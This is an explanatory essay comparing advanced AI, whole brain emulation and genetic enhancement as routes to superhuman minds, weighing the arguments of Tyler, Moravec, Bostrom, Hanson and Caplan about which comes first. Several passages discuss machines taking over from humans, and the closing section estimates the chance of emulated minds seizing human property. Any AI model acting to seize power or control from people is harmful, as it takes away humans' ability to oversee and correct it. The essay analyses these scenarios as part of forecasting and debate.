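# Which comes first and shapes the long-run future: advanced AI, mind uploading or human genetic enhancement

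## The three technologies, and what it means to come first

Artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation and human genetic enhancement could each produce minds more capable than any alive today. AI researchers try to build such a mind in software. Brain emulation would copy an existing human brain into a computer, and genetic enhancement would change people's genes. The three technologies are at very different stages of development, and writers disagree about which will arrive first and which will most shape the long-run future.

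*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, lists four ways to reach greater-than-human intelligence: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. The first three depend largely on better hardware. Vinge relied mainly on the hardware trend when he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His list has no separate entry for brain emulation.

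There are three competing views about which technology will come first. In one, AI comes first, far surpasses human ability, and leaves genetic engineering a niche activity. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that emulated brains, which he calls ems, will come first. The philosopher David Pearce expects enhanced humans to remain the main actors.

### Artificial intelligence and AI takeoff

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can. Forecasters' definitions vary considerably, which matters when comparing their predicted dates for AGI. AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly the level of AGI to far beyond it, whether that takes days or decades.

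The usual reason for expecting a takeoff comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument using three levels of ability. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He allowed decades for each step up, which he called conservative, and said that a guess of years would not be unreasonable.

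Chalmers also separated growth in intelligence from growth in speed, and the arithmetic of speed shows what a fast takeoff requires. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are AI systems running on those same processors. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

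2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

In theory, then, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physical limits would stop the series early, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits. Improvements may also get harder to find. If each doubling needs twice as much work as the one before, the designers' extra speed only offsets the extra work, and every doubling takes two calendar years. Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed is about which of these patterns AI research will resemble.

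### Whole brain emulation

*Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. This approach is attractive because it does not require anyone to work out what intelligence is, since a sufficiently good copy would have it if the original did.

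This report distinguishes *emulation* from *simulation*, following *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018). A simulation aims only at the outward behaviour, while an emulation copies the low-level functions that cause the behaviour. A chatbot that imitates someone's letters, however convincingly, would be a simulation of that person, because an emulation has to start from the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) accordingly divides the field into neural dynamics (the activity of neurons), connectomics (the reconstruction of the brain's wiring) and computational neuroscience, which supplies the models.

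A perfectly faithful emulation would be as clever as the person it came from, but it would have the advantages of software. Its owners could run it on faster hardware and copy it. *Whole brain emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) also mentions backups. A thousand copies of one good engineer, each running at ten times human speed, would do ten thousand engineer-years of work in a calendar year. Vinge called a mind that is merely faster "weak superhumanity" and doubted that speed alone would lead to a stronger kind. A dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years, he suggested, might never arrive at a single human insight. He thought the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. Researchers could at least attempt such rewiring on an emulation, since its whole structure would be in a file they could alter and test.

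Mind uploading means emulating a specific person on a computer, on the view that this transfers the person's mind. Whether it would do so depends on two philosophical problems, consciousness and personal identity, but we don't have to solve either to ask which technology will shape the future. Chalmers likewise argues that AI systems whose outputs appear superintelligent would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

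Emulation can also be classified as a kind of AI, however. Chalmers argues that AI is possible because the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate this machine, and a working emulation would be an AI. Critics have disputed each step. J. R. Lucas held that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose that no computational machine can emulate human thought, and John Searle and Ned Block that even a successful emulation might have no mind. But if the whole argument is right, emulation is a kind of AI, and it no longer makes sense to ask which of the two comes first. From here on, "AI" therefore means only systems that nobody copied from a particular brain.

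### Human genetic enhancement

Three techniques go under this name, and they differ in whom they affect and in how far along they are.

Embryo selection lets parents use genetic predictions to choose which embryo to implant. A couple undergoing in vitro fertilisation usually has several embryos, and a laboratory can read the DNA of each and compute a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Because the technique doesn't alter any genes, parents can only pick the best of the embryos that chance has produced. Companies already sell it. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) describes one of them, Nucleus Genomics, which says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and offer predictions about height, body mass index and intelligence.

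Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so the resulting person carries the change in every cell and can pass it on. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies from edited embryos in 2018, two girls he had tried to make resistant to HIV, and went to prison for it. About 70 countries have laws against starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, according to *Genetiškai redaguoti kūdikiai*, a Lithuanian news report from diena.lt. Standard CRISPR editing cuts both strands of the DNA, and an embryo can lose a whole chromosome as a result. Base editing, a newer method, changes a single DNA letter without the double cut. Hurt (2026) reports in *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* that Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University used base editing on early human embryos and detected no chromosomal alterations, though the group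 calls clinical use "premature".

Somatic editing changes body cells in a living patient, whose children do not inherit the change. It is ordinary medicine, though very new. American regulators approved the first two gene therapies for sickle-cell disease in 2023, and in 2025 doctors used base editing to treat a baby with a dangerous enzyme deficiency. These treatments were meant to treat disease, not to improve healthy people. Still, somatic editing is the only one of the three techniques that could in principle enhance somebody who already exists.

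Selection and germline editing might produce more capable minds by giving children more favourable genetic variants. Those children could then use better techniques for their own children. Whatever the size of the gains, each round takes a human generation, which limits the pace.

### Four senses of "first"

"First" can refer to any of four events in the history of a technology:

- a first demonstration, in which someone shows that the thing can be done at all;
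- a useful version, good enough that people choose it for its results;
- use at scale, when it makes a visible difference to an economy or a population;
- decisive influence, when it does more than anything else to determine what happens next.

Arrival, meaning the first working use of a technology, comes early in this list, and dominance comes last. Years can separate one event from the next, and a technology may stop at any point along the way. Germline editing was demonstrated in 2018, but NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that most scientists still think it premature to make babies from edited embryos.

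As of autumn 2026, for example, parents can pay to have embryos screened for intelligence, though how well this works is disputed. If "first" means first to be sold, genetic enhancement has already come before AGI and mind uploading. But it has hardly affected the wider world, because any children selected this way are still too young to invent things or govern.

AGI is nearly the reverse case, since people disagree about whether it exists. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test, and there is no generally accepted test. Even a single benchmark can leave the matter unclear. On ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar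 environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The benchmark's makers warn against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI.

The proposed dates for AGI therefore span several years, partly because definitions differ. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks language models were already general in 2023, if not very good. In the same article, the AI researcher Joscha Bach replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet to learn. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI in 2028 or 2029 and says present systems still lack continuous learning and dependable memory, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

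Yet the pursuit of AGI has, in Musser's words, "steered trillions of dollars in investment". Embryo screening has had nowhere near that influence, even though it has clearly arrived and AGI's arrival is still in dispute. A forecast that gives only the date of a first success is therefore a poor guide to which technology will dominate.

### Why the order matters

The order of the three technologies matters because the first to have large effects can change the prospects of the others.

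The first technology to arrive may speed up the others. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to accelerate progress of every kind. If he was right, the second technology might follow the first quite closely. AI is already helping genetic research on a small scale. When NPR visited Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to correct disease mutations in embryos, the company was testing gene editors that scientists had designed with the help of AI. Genetic enhancement could also speed up the other two technologies, if enhanced researchers turned out to be better at building AI or modelling brains.

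The first technology to arrive may also displace the others by removing the reason to pursue them. A country might want cleverer engineers to compete with its neighbours, but it would have much less use for a twenty-five-year genetic enhancement programme if software could already do the engineering. Parents might still select embryos for their own reasons, with little effect on the course of events.

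The makers of the first technology may also forbid the others. Chalmers lists "defeaters" that could prevent superintelligence even where the capacity to build it exists, and one is a decision by people "or our successors" to stop the research. If the successors are ems or enhanced humans, they will make that choice about AI. Vinge doubted that bans would work, because he thought the competitive advantage of each advance was so compelling that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. The legal scholar R. Alta Charo has a similar fear about edited embryos, and told NPR that she expects "genome-editing tourism" to places with looser rules. Even so, existing laws have kept embryo editing out of ordinary fertility clinics in much of the world, so a ban can work to some extent, at least where the advantage is still small.

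The longest-lasting effect may be on values and institutions, because whoever holds the advantage at the start may be able to set rules that later arrivals cannot easily undo. Vinge thought the singularity was unavoidable if it was possible, but that people could still set its initial conditions. He had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building machines, but he ended up unsure. He thought amplified people might form "a rather sinister elite", with competitive instincts that evolution had shaped for deadlier times, whereas a mind built from scratch might be more benign. An em would begin with the traits of the person whose brain was scanned, as *Uploading Brain into Computer* assumes, and the paper's subtitle asks whom to upload first. If ems came first, the character of a few early volunteers could matter a great deal.

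## The view that AI comes first and dominates

People who expect AI to arrive first usually expect it to stay ahead. They think engineers will build machines more capable than people before anyone can emulate a human brain, and before genetic enhancement has had time to change humanity much. They expect those machines to do the most to shape the long-run future. Tim Tyler, who writes about evolution and machine intelligence, holds this view in full. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued for much of it in 1978, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom defends a more cautious version.

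### From designed organisms to dominant machines

In his essay *The Engineered Future*, Tyler argues that future organisms will be deliberately designed, because designers have more tools than natural selection has. Engineers can use the mechanisms of conventional evolution, which are random mutation, sexual reproduction and selection. They can also make a particular change on purpose, combine genes from species that could never mate, pass on improvements an individual acquired during its life, and test a design in simulation before building it. Tyler therefore thinks their results are "practically bound to be superior".

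Genetic engineers could use most of the same tools on people, so the argument so far doesn't favour machines. Tyler considers three routes to a designed future. Machines could take over from humans, humans could merge with machines until the machine part dominated, or humans could redesign themselves through germline engineering. He thinks a machine takeover is the most probable, mainly because he considers existing organisms a poor foundation. Natural selection cobbled them together, and he calls the result "inscrutable and unmaintainable". In *Angelic Foundations*, he instead expects digital minds with separate hardware and software, which their owners can upgrade, back up and repair one module at a time.

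Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, relied on economic competition to explain how machines would end up in charge, which better design alone would not bring about. Machines only as clever as people would already have a large advantage, he argued, because they would cost less to make and maintain and could work without tiring. Organisations and societies that used them would grow richer than those that refused. Like Good, he expected machines to design their successors.

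Ten years later, in *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without people, "our DNA will find itself out of a job". AGI could arrive some time before machines dominate in this sense, because a program that outperforms every human researcher would still depend on people to run the chip factories and power stations.

### Tyler's case against brain emulation

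An emulation would share many of the advantages of digital minds, and some people who would rather not build on the human body still think the brain is worth copying. Tyler grants in *Against Whole Brain Emulation* that this approach is attractive because a copied adult brain needs no schooling and its makers can reproduce its large-scale structure without understanding it.

Supporters of mind uploading often compare it to emulating a computer. An old console game will run on a modern laptop if someone writes a program that reproduces the behaviour of the console's processor. The processor has a fairly short list of instructions it can carry out, and the programmer doesn't need to know anything about the games.

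Tyler thinks the comparison with a games console misleads people about where the complexity is. Most of a console's complexity is in its games, which is why people bother to write emulators. He argues that most of a brain's complexity comes from its fine structure and its environment, which together produce its large-scale organisation. A brain also has no natural boundary between the program and the machine that runs it. When someone learns a new word, for example, connections between neurons change physically, so the tissue that stores the word also processes it.

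This makes emulation harder but doesn't prove it impossible. Researchers could copy hardware and software together if their scan recorded everything that affects behaviour. Tyler does give us reason to doubt that a short list of rules would be enough. Estimates of the necessary detail vary widely. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to part of Bostrom's book, mentions the possibility that the connections between neurons and some basic neuron models would be enough. It also mentions the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that an emulation would have to model the brain down to its molecules and is therefore infeasible.

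Tyler's remaining objections are about money and demand. He says the organisations best placed to pay for intelligent machines, such as search-engine companies, hedge funds and the American National Security Agency, typically want something enormous with superhuman abilities. A brain scan would give them one human-sized agent that still needed a body, real or virtual. He suggests that customers might not want a person either, because nobody will buy a toilet-cleaning robot that wants to emigrate to Australia and become a television star. He adds that human minds get angry too easily to be safe.

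The objection about size is weak, since the owner of one working em could copy it and run the copies fast. Tyler has a better point about the years before an em works. He calls emulation "a technology which doesn't work" and says it therefore has no applications and little prospect of funding. The makers of a chess program can sell it even though it falls far short of general intelligence, but it is much less clear what anyone would do with a partial emulation of a person.

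### What the flight analogy supports

Tyler expects people to lose interest in emulation once other machines are intelligent, much as few people now want to build aeroplanes with flapping wings. Engineers knew from birds that flight was possible and got ideas from them, but worked out the details themselves instead of scanning and copying birds. He thinks this is the usual pattern, and gives the examples of water filters, which are not scanned kidneys, and submarines, which do not closely resemble fish.

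These examples show that copying was unnecessary, but they are much weaker evidence that copying is harder. Failed attempts to fly with flapping wings suggest that imitation was the worse method in that case, though they imitated only the visible motion of birds. No one could scan a bird cell by cell and run the result, so the history of aviation offers no comparison between that kind of copying and designing a machine from scratch.

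In other fields, copying has worked very well. Drug companies make human insulin by giving bacteria or yeast the human gene for it. They could copy the hormone instead of inventing one because scientists could read the gene exactly and the microbes already had the machinery to follow it. Emulation would similarly need a complete readout of the brain and a system able to run it. Whether copying is easier than inventing seems to depend on how close people are to having both, which can't be learned from examples in aviation.

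Tyler's list also includes only successes. Physicists have known roughly how fusion powers the Sun since the 1930s, yet nobody has built a commercial fusion power station. Even if engineers don't have to copy nature's design, they may take a very long time to find one that works.

The analogy is also limited because an aeroplane replaces only part of a bird. It carries people faster than any bird could, but it can't perch on a twig, find its own food or lay eggs. Air travel doesn't require those abilities, whereas AGI by definition needs a broad range of abilities. The analogy therefore better supports the prediction that machines will beat us at chosen tasks than the prediction that they will beat us at everything. It also has little force for someone who wants to upload her own mind, since a different and cleverer mind would not be a substitute.

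Kokotajlo draws a more limited lesson from the same comparison in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. He argues that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that powerful AI will be difficult to build, because evolution typically produces complex and mysterious designs even where a simple one would work almost as well for human purposes. This suggests that AI designers have an advantage over anyone copying a brain, though not when AI will arrive. A designer can leave out everything that isn't needed for intelligence, while a copier has to deal with whatever complexity affects the brain's behaviour. The size of the advantage depends on how much of the complexity is unnecessary.

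### Why Bostrom puts AI ahead of emulation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treats AI as the most plausible route to superintelligence but takes brain emulation seriously as a rival. He divides emulation into three capabilities: scanning a brain, turning the scans into a model, and having enough hardware to run it. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, he thought all three looked attainable through incremental progress by very roughly the middle of the century.

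In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a general-audience article in The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that several paths should eventually lead to superintelligence but "we don't know which of them will get there first". He also acknowledged that brain emulation would need no deep theoretical breakthrough.

Bostrom doubted that emulation would come first because he thought work towards it would probably produce neuromorphic AI sooner, meaning AI that borrows some of the brain's principles without reproducing its biology. Someone who learned how a piece of cortex stores memories, for instance, could use the same method in an ordinary program without copying the rest of the brain. Bostrom thought this would probably happen before researchers could make even a crude copy of a brain, with a distorted, roughly human mind, and that a faithful emulation would probably take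 longer still.

This is hard to reconcile with Tyler's claim that unfinished emulation work has no use, because on Bostrom's account it would help build AI. They reach similar conclusions from nearly opposite premises. Tyler thinks emulation loses because nobody will pay for the intermediate stages, while Bostrom thinks it could lose even with generous funding, because AI developers would use its results before emulation researchers had finished.

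Moravec's later work fits Bostrom's account quite well. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he called the direct imitation of nervous systems "very slow", partly because examining working brains is tedious, though he acknowledged that new instruments might change this. He preferred to build robots of gradually increasing ability, with occasional "biological peeks" at how animals do it. He was open to uploading, and his 1978 essay describes an operation that replaces a conscious patient's brain with a computer, about a hundred neurons at a time. But the surgeon is a robot, so fairly advanced AI must already exist before the operation can happen.

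Emulation could still come first if the brain were easier to copy than to learn from. Researchers might be able to measure every relevant property of its neurons without knowing which ones made the brain intelligent. They could then run a copy, but they would have no principles to pass on to AI developers. Hanson's case for emulation relies on a similar idea, as he thinks it needs less insight than AI does.

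Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey in which Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked respondents to choose one or more research approaches that might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Among respondents drawn from the hundred most-cited AI researchers, 0% chose whole brain emulation, compared with 46% of people who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. These prominent researchers may know little about brain scanning, and the conference participants had chosen to attend events about an ambitious goal. The survey covered only machine intelligence, so it left out genetic enhancement.

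### The claim that genetic engineering will be a niche activity

Moravec considered genetic engineering as a way for people to keep up with machines, and rejected it. Humans could design their descendants using mathematics, simulation and experiment, as they design aeroplanes, but Moravec thought this was "just building robots out of protein". In *Mind Children*, he likewise called a genetically engineered superhuman a second-rate robot.

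Moravec pointed out that protein is stable only within a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, is damaged by radiation, and rules out many methods of construction. These are serious handicaps in the colonisation of space, which he was writing about, but they matter much less on Earth, where the more important limit is how fast a brain can work. He estimated that a human brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to change state about a thousand times a second. Genetic engineers might add neurons or improve their connections, but they would still be working with slow parts, whereas the switches in a modern chip can operate billions of times a second. Bostrom writes in The Conversation that the ultimate limits of information processing in machines far exceed those of a biological cortex "however far enhanced".

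The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) compared improving the human brain to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, and thought it would be easier to build the 747. If every length in a bird's body became ten times greater, its wings would have a hundred times the area but its body would weigh a thousand times as much, so each square metre of wing would have to support ten times the weight. A breeder would also have to redesign the bones, muscles and lungs while keeping the bird alive at every stage. Similarly, every change to the human brain has to produce a child who can be born, grow up and live a decent life.

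Tyler's analogy compares two ways of making something new, while Yudkowsky's concerns the difficulty of modifying something that already exists. Yudkowsky's is a reasonable argument against very large changes but a much weaker one against small changes, because breeding a somewhat bigger bird is easy. Farmers have bred turkeys far heavier than any in the wild, although the heaviest breeds can no longer fly. Even if nobody could breed a superintelligent human, modestly enhancing many scientists might still have considerable effects.

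Tyler's main objection to genetically engineering humans is the time it would take. In *Angelic Foundations*, he says that germline engineering would need several generations of testing and adjustment before it could achieve much. Somatic therapy avoids the wait, but he considers it "relatively weak medicine" with safety problems of its own. He also mentions the "yuck factor", the disgust many people feel at the idea.

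Some arithmetic shows how large the difference in pace is. Suppose that parents select or edit an embryo in 2026 and that the child becomes a working scientist at 25. That happens in 2051. If this scientist then improves the technique and applies it to a new embryo, the second generation starts work in 2076. In 1978 Moravec reported that the cost of computing was falling by a factor of ten every five years, which would come to a factor of 100,000 in each 25-year generation:

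10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000

By 1994 Moravec was giving a slower long-run rate of a thousandfold improvement every twenty years. Even at that rate, computing would improve about 5,600-fold in the time it takes a child to grow up.

Cheaper computing does not guarantee greater intelligence, as Moravec's forecasts illustrate. In 1978 he expected truly smart machines by 2010. In 1994 he put robots with human-scale reasoning in the 2030s. The later forecast is 20 to 30 years behind the earlier one, which is only about one human generation. The argument from pace can therefore hold even if forecasts of AI's arrival are wrong by a few decades. It would be much weaker if AI took another century, because genetic engineers would then have time for several rounds of enhancement.

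The niche claim is that genetic engineering will continue, and may matter a great deal to the families who use it, but will not shape the long-run future, because brains made of protein can't be improved as far as machines can and each improvement takes a human generation. Tyler does not use the word "niche" himself. He writes that projects with other foundations will "overtake and eclipse human-based development plans".

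Some supporters of human enhancement accept part of this reasoning. Tyler quotes Gregory Stock, whose book *Redesigning Humans* defends building on human biology. Stock expected medicine and biology to govern the immediate future "unless the extremely rapid machine transcendence predicted by Moravec and Kurzweil plays out". (Ray Kurzweil is an inventor known for forecasting rapid progress in AI.) Tyler complains that Stock then hardly discusses this exception. But they agree more than Tyler's tone suggests, since both think the importance of genetic engineering depends heavily on how soon AI arrives.

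Bostrom gives genetics a larger role. He thinks that enhanced people would make faster progress in computer science, so machines would overtake us sooner. In The Conversation he nevertheless calls biological enhancement "perhaps the most attractive path", because he would prefer a more competent generation to manage the transition. If that happened, machines would still end up dominant, but genetic engineering would have influenced who built them and how carefully. The enhanced children would have to grow up before someone else built those machines.

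### Tyler's reasons in the light of today's AI

Tyler wrote these essays before companies had built chatbots by training neural networks on enormous amounts of human text. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers until it can predict well what comes next in the text, and developers then train it further to be useful. The development of these chatbots has strengthened some of his arguments and weakened others.

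Tyler was right that machines could learn quickly whenever their training data was on the internet. He was answering the argument that emulations would have an advantage because a copied brain is already trained. Language models learn much of what people have written down without anyone scanning a brain, which removes a good deal of that advantage.

His guess about funders was also good. Google, a search-engine company, became one of the leading AI developers, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Unfinished AI also proved easy to sell, while emulation has had no comparable product. Companies were charging for chatbots that made frequent mistakes, and investors were funding larger models, well before anyone could plausibly say that AGI had arrived.

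Tyler was less accurate about what the machines would be like. He expected economic pressure to push AI towards work that complements human abilities rather than competes with them. Leading AI companies now say they want to build AGI, which would compete with people directly.

He also thought it would be "very strange" if machine intelligence were much like ours. Language models may work very differently inside, and they need far more words than any child hears, but they can explain, argue and joke in recognisably human ways because they learned from text people wrote. In a sense, their developers copied human behaviour without copying the brain, which makes a language model closer to a simulation than to an emulation. The flight analogy fits language models poorly, because engineers didn't design aeroplanes by training a system to imitate birds.

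For the same reason, AI built without brain scans can still have some of the human faults that worried Tyler. Angry and dishonest people wrote some of the training text, and developers have to train their models not to imitate them.

The contrast between a tidy machine and a messy brain has only partly held up. Engineers can copy a neural network, back it up and move it to new hardware, as Tyler said they would. But nobody designed its billions of weights one by one or can read them as a programmer reads code. When a model behaves badly, its developers often have to retrain it and test whether the problem is gone, which is closer to breeding than to the modular repairs he had in mind. Bostrom had hoped for a more mathematical approach that would require programmers to understand what they were making. In The Conversation he warned that methods relying on brute computing power could more easily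 succeed without that understanding.

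## The view that brain emulation comes first

Like Bostrom, Robin Hanson thinks people could create machine intelligence without understanding how it works, but he expects them to do it by copying brains. Since 1994 he has argued that emulated brains, or ems, could arrive before human-level AI and would then transform the economy. His case depends on AI being very slow to build, and on neuroscientists being able to copy a brain without giving AI developers what they need to build human-level AI first.

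### Copying a brain without a theory of intelligence

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared brain emulation to porting software, or making an existing program run on a new kind of machine. A programmer who ports software needs to understand only the language it is written in, whereas one who writes a replacement from scratch has to understand the job the program does. Hanson thought AI researchers were trying to write the replacement, and that this might be one of the hardest design tasks people ever face.

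In a brain, the "language" would be the behaviour of small units such as synapses, single cells or clusters of cells. Each unit has an internal state and a limited number of ways to affect its neighbours. For every kind of unit, researchers would need a rule of this form:

next state = f(present state, incoming signals)

They would then take a real brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run all the rules together on a computer. If the rules were good enough, the whole model should respond as the person would have. Nobody would need to know why this arrangement of units can do algebra or tell a joke.

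Hanson argued that good enough rules must exist, because ordinary physics is local and a brain keeps working when slightly disturbed, though he granted that they might be hard to find. His argument does not establish how much detail the rules would need. He thought a model that left out something like the hormonal regulation of emotion would probably go crazy or attempt suicide. The argument does avoid Tyler's objection to such comparisons, because Hanson's method would copy program and machine together.

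Emulation could succeed abruptly, because an almost-right emulation may be useless. A contributor to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compares developing it to picking the lock on a store of nanotechnology left nearby by an advanced civilisation. Better lockpicks would produce no nanotechnology until the lock opened. Hanson also expected a sharp transition, and thought political delay would make it sharper because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime.

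### The estimate that AI needs centuries

Porting would let emulation researchers avoid a problem that AI researchers have to solve, but we can't infer from this how long that problem will take to solve. In 1994 Hanson relied on his own impression from nine years in AI research, and he presented the early arrival of uploads as likely rather than certain.

He later asked other people. Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, a talk that shares its title with his 2016 book, described putting a question to researchers who had worked in AI for at least twenty years. How much of the distance to human-level ability had they covered in that time? They typically answered 5 to 10%, and had noticed no acceleration. At a steady rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries:

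20 years ÷ 0.10 = 200 years

20 years ÷ 0.05 = 400 years

On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson guessed that ems would arrive within roughly a century. He added that the date was not central, because he expected ems to come before AI built by the usual methods even if they took many centuries. Recent AI demonstrations had convinced some people that this time was different, but Hanson remembered earlier ones that had looked just as impressive at the time.

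The assumption of a steady rate matters a great deal. If researchers covered 5% of the distance in the first twenty years and doubled their rate every twenty years, they would have covered 75% after eighty years (5 + 10 + 20 + 40) and would finish about six years later, instead of after four centuries. The percentages are also specialists' guesses about how far they are from something nobody has built. A method that worked across many specialities could make most of these guesses wrong at once, and language models seem to be such a method. Much the same training now produces systems that translate, write programs and summarise contracts, which used to be separate lines of research.

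Two to four centuries looks far too long, even if the industry leaders who expect AGI within a few years are wrong by several decades. A reader commented on Hanson's post that it had aged badly.

Hanson kept this forecast after chatbots became popular. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that in 2024 he still expected ems to arrive before other forms of cheap AGI. Because the forecast covers only cheap AGI, an AGI that cost more to run than a human worker could arrive first without proving him wrong.

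Hanson also made an argument that does not depend on ems coming first, in another Overcoming Bias post written when Windows 10 was the current version. New technologies sometimes replace old ones almost completely, as asphalt has replaced gravel on busy roads. But where a technology has many different uses, the old one often survives long afterward, which is why people still walk and build with wood. Mental work is extremely varied, so Hanson expected computers to take it over gradually and thought it was "crazy" to expect one team to invent AGI with a few key insights. Computers' great advantage over people has been hardware that keeps improving. Ems would run on the same hardware, so he thought they might even win back jobs that people had lost to computers.

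In the book he had put the chance that his analysis would be a useful guide at 5% or more, or 30% if his main assumptions held. This argument led him to raise the overall figure to 80% in the post. Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that the book puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand.

The 80% is broader than the chance that ems arrive before AI, because Hanson would count the book as still fairly relevant if ems earned only a tenth of world income soon after they appeared, with other software perhaps earning most of the rest. The argument also assumes that brains keep some advantage over AI on equal hardware. He thought they would because a brain is so well integrated, whereas programmers build software in separate modules. This difference is smaller between brains and trained neural networks.

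### What copied workers would do to wages and growth

Hanson's 1994 essay gives the example of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Suppose that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and that a copy of her needs $20,000 a year to pay for computing, basic comforts and the loan that funded the copying. If she thinks a life on $20,000 is worth living, she can agree to be copied, and a lender can expect to be repaid. The same is true of the next copy, but the wage falls as more copies look for work, and the copying stops only when the wage gets close to $20,000.

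A few contract lawyers willing to be copied would be enough to start this, as long as there were too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. Most other contract lawyers would then lose their jobs, even though the world would have more contract lawyers than ever. Human populations can't grow this way, because children take decades to raise and train, while a copied adult can start work at once. Economies have also recently grown faster than families.

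Copying would also change what workers are like, because lenders would look for capable people who value life even when it is hard, and whose copies could therefore repay loans out of low wages. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. He calculated that, with molecular-scale computers, a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall could house a mind running about 260 times faster than ours on about 16 watts. Billions of such people could live in one high-rise if builders could supply enough power and cooling.

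Ordinary people would earn much less, but Hanson expected total wealth to rise, so anyone who owned shares or land could still end up better off. He advised readers to diversify their savings. He thought governments should tax uploads and compensate the people who lost out rather than ban copying, which would probably happen in another country anyway.

In the book he assumed that an em economy would double every month, and Econlib quotes two of his reasons. The first is that some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If making the other half took equally long, a printer could reproduce itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in about five weeks. The second is that farming societies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial societies much faster than farming ones. Another jump of similar size would give a doubling time between a week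 and a month.

In his Econlib review, fellow economist Bryan Caplan called this the book's "single craziest claim". He thinks a real economy has hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to scarce natural resources, and that ems would have to wait for slow humans wherever they were bad at some crucial task. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Hanson puts today's doubling time at roughly fifteen years, so the economy would then double in about seven and a half years instead of a month. Caplan's objection is strong because a factory can only grow as fast as its slowest essential input, and even a printer that copies itself needs space and someone to supply its materials.

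### Caplan's objection that ems would be like robots

Caplan's main criticism is that Hanson overstates how much ems would differ from other AI. In much of the book, Hanson reasons that ems will behave as humans usually do because they are copies of humans. But he also says that employers would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan asks why they wouldn't choose the most robot-like people they could find, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". In a shorter list of objections on Econlib (2016), he concluded that the difference between ems and other AI "will be modest", and that it is silly to discuss ems' love lives.

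If Caplan is right, it matters less than Hanson thinks whether brain emulation or advanced AI comes first, because either would give employers an enormous supply of obedient software workers.

In the comments under Econlib's review, one reader suggested that anyone able to emulate a brain would keep the intellect and remove the self-awareness. Hanson replied that we know of no separate part for self-awareness that could be removed while the rest kept working. Another reader asked why an employer wouldn't switch an em off after each task, and Hanson pointed out that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers.

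These replies give some reason to think that ems would remain whole people with memories, but they do not address the point about selection. Hanson himself predicted strong selection in 1994. Caplan seems right that the average person's habits today are a poor guide to how a few dozen heavily copied workaholics would behave. But even a very docile person has friends, remembers a childhood and can come to resent an employer, so "modest" probably understates the difference.

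Caplan also disagrees with Hanson about who would be in charge. Hanson writes that ems would sideline ordinary humans, who would live comfortably on their investments. Caplan replies that people who own nearly everything are not marginal, and that ems would dominate them no more than employees dominate shareholders. Hanson told a commenter with a similar view to consider how much control shareholders really have over public companies.

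Caplan then argues that Hanson's own assumptions make the owners unsafe. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he says, the chance in one human year would be around 40%. That requires about a hundred em generations a year:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

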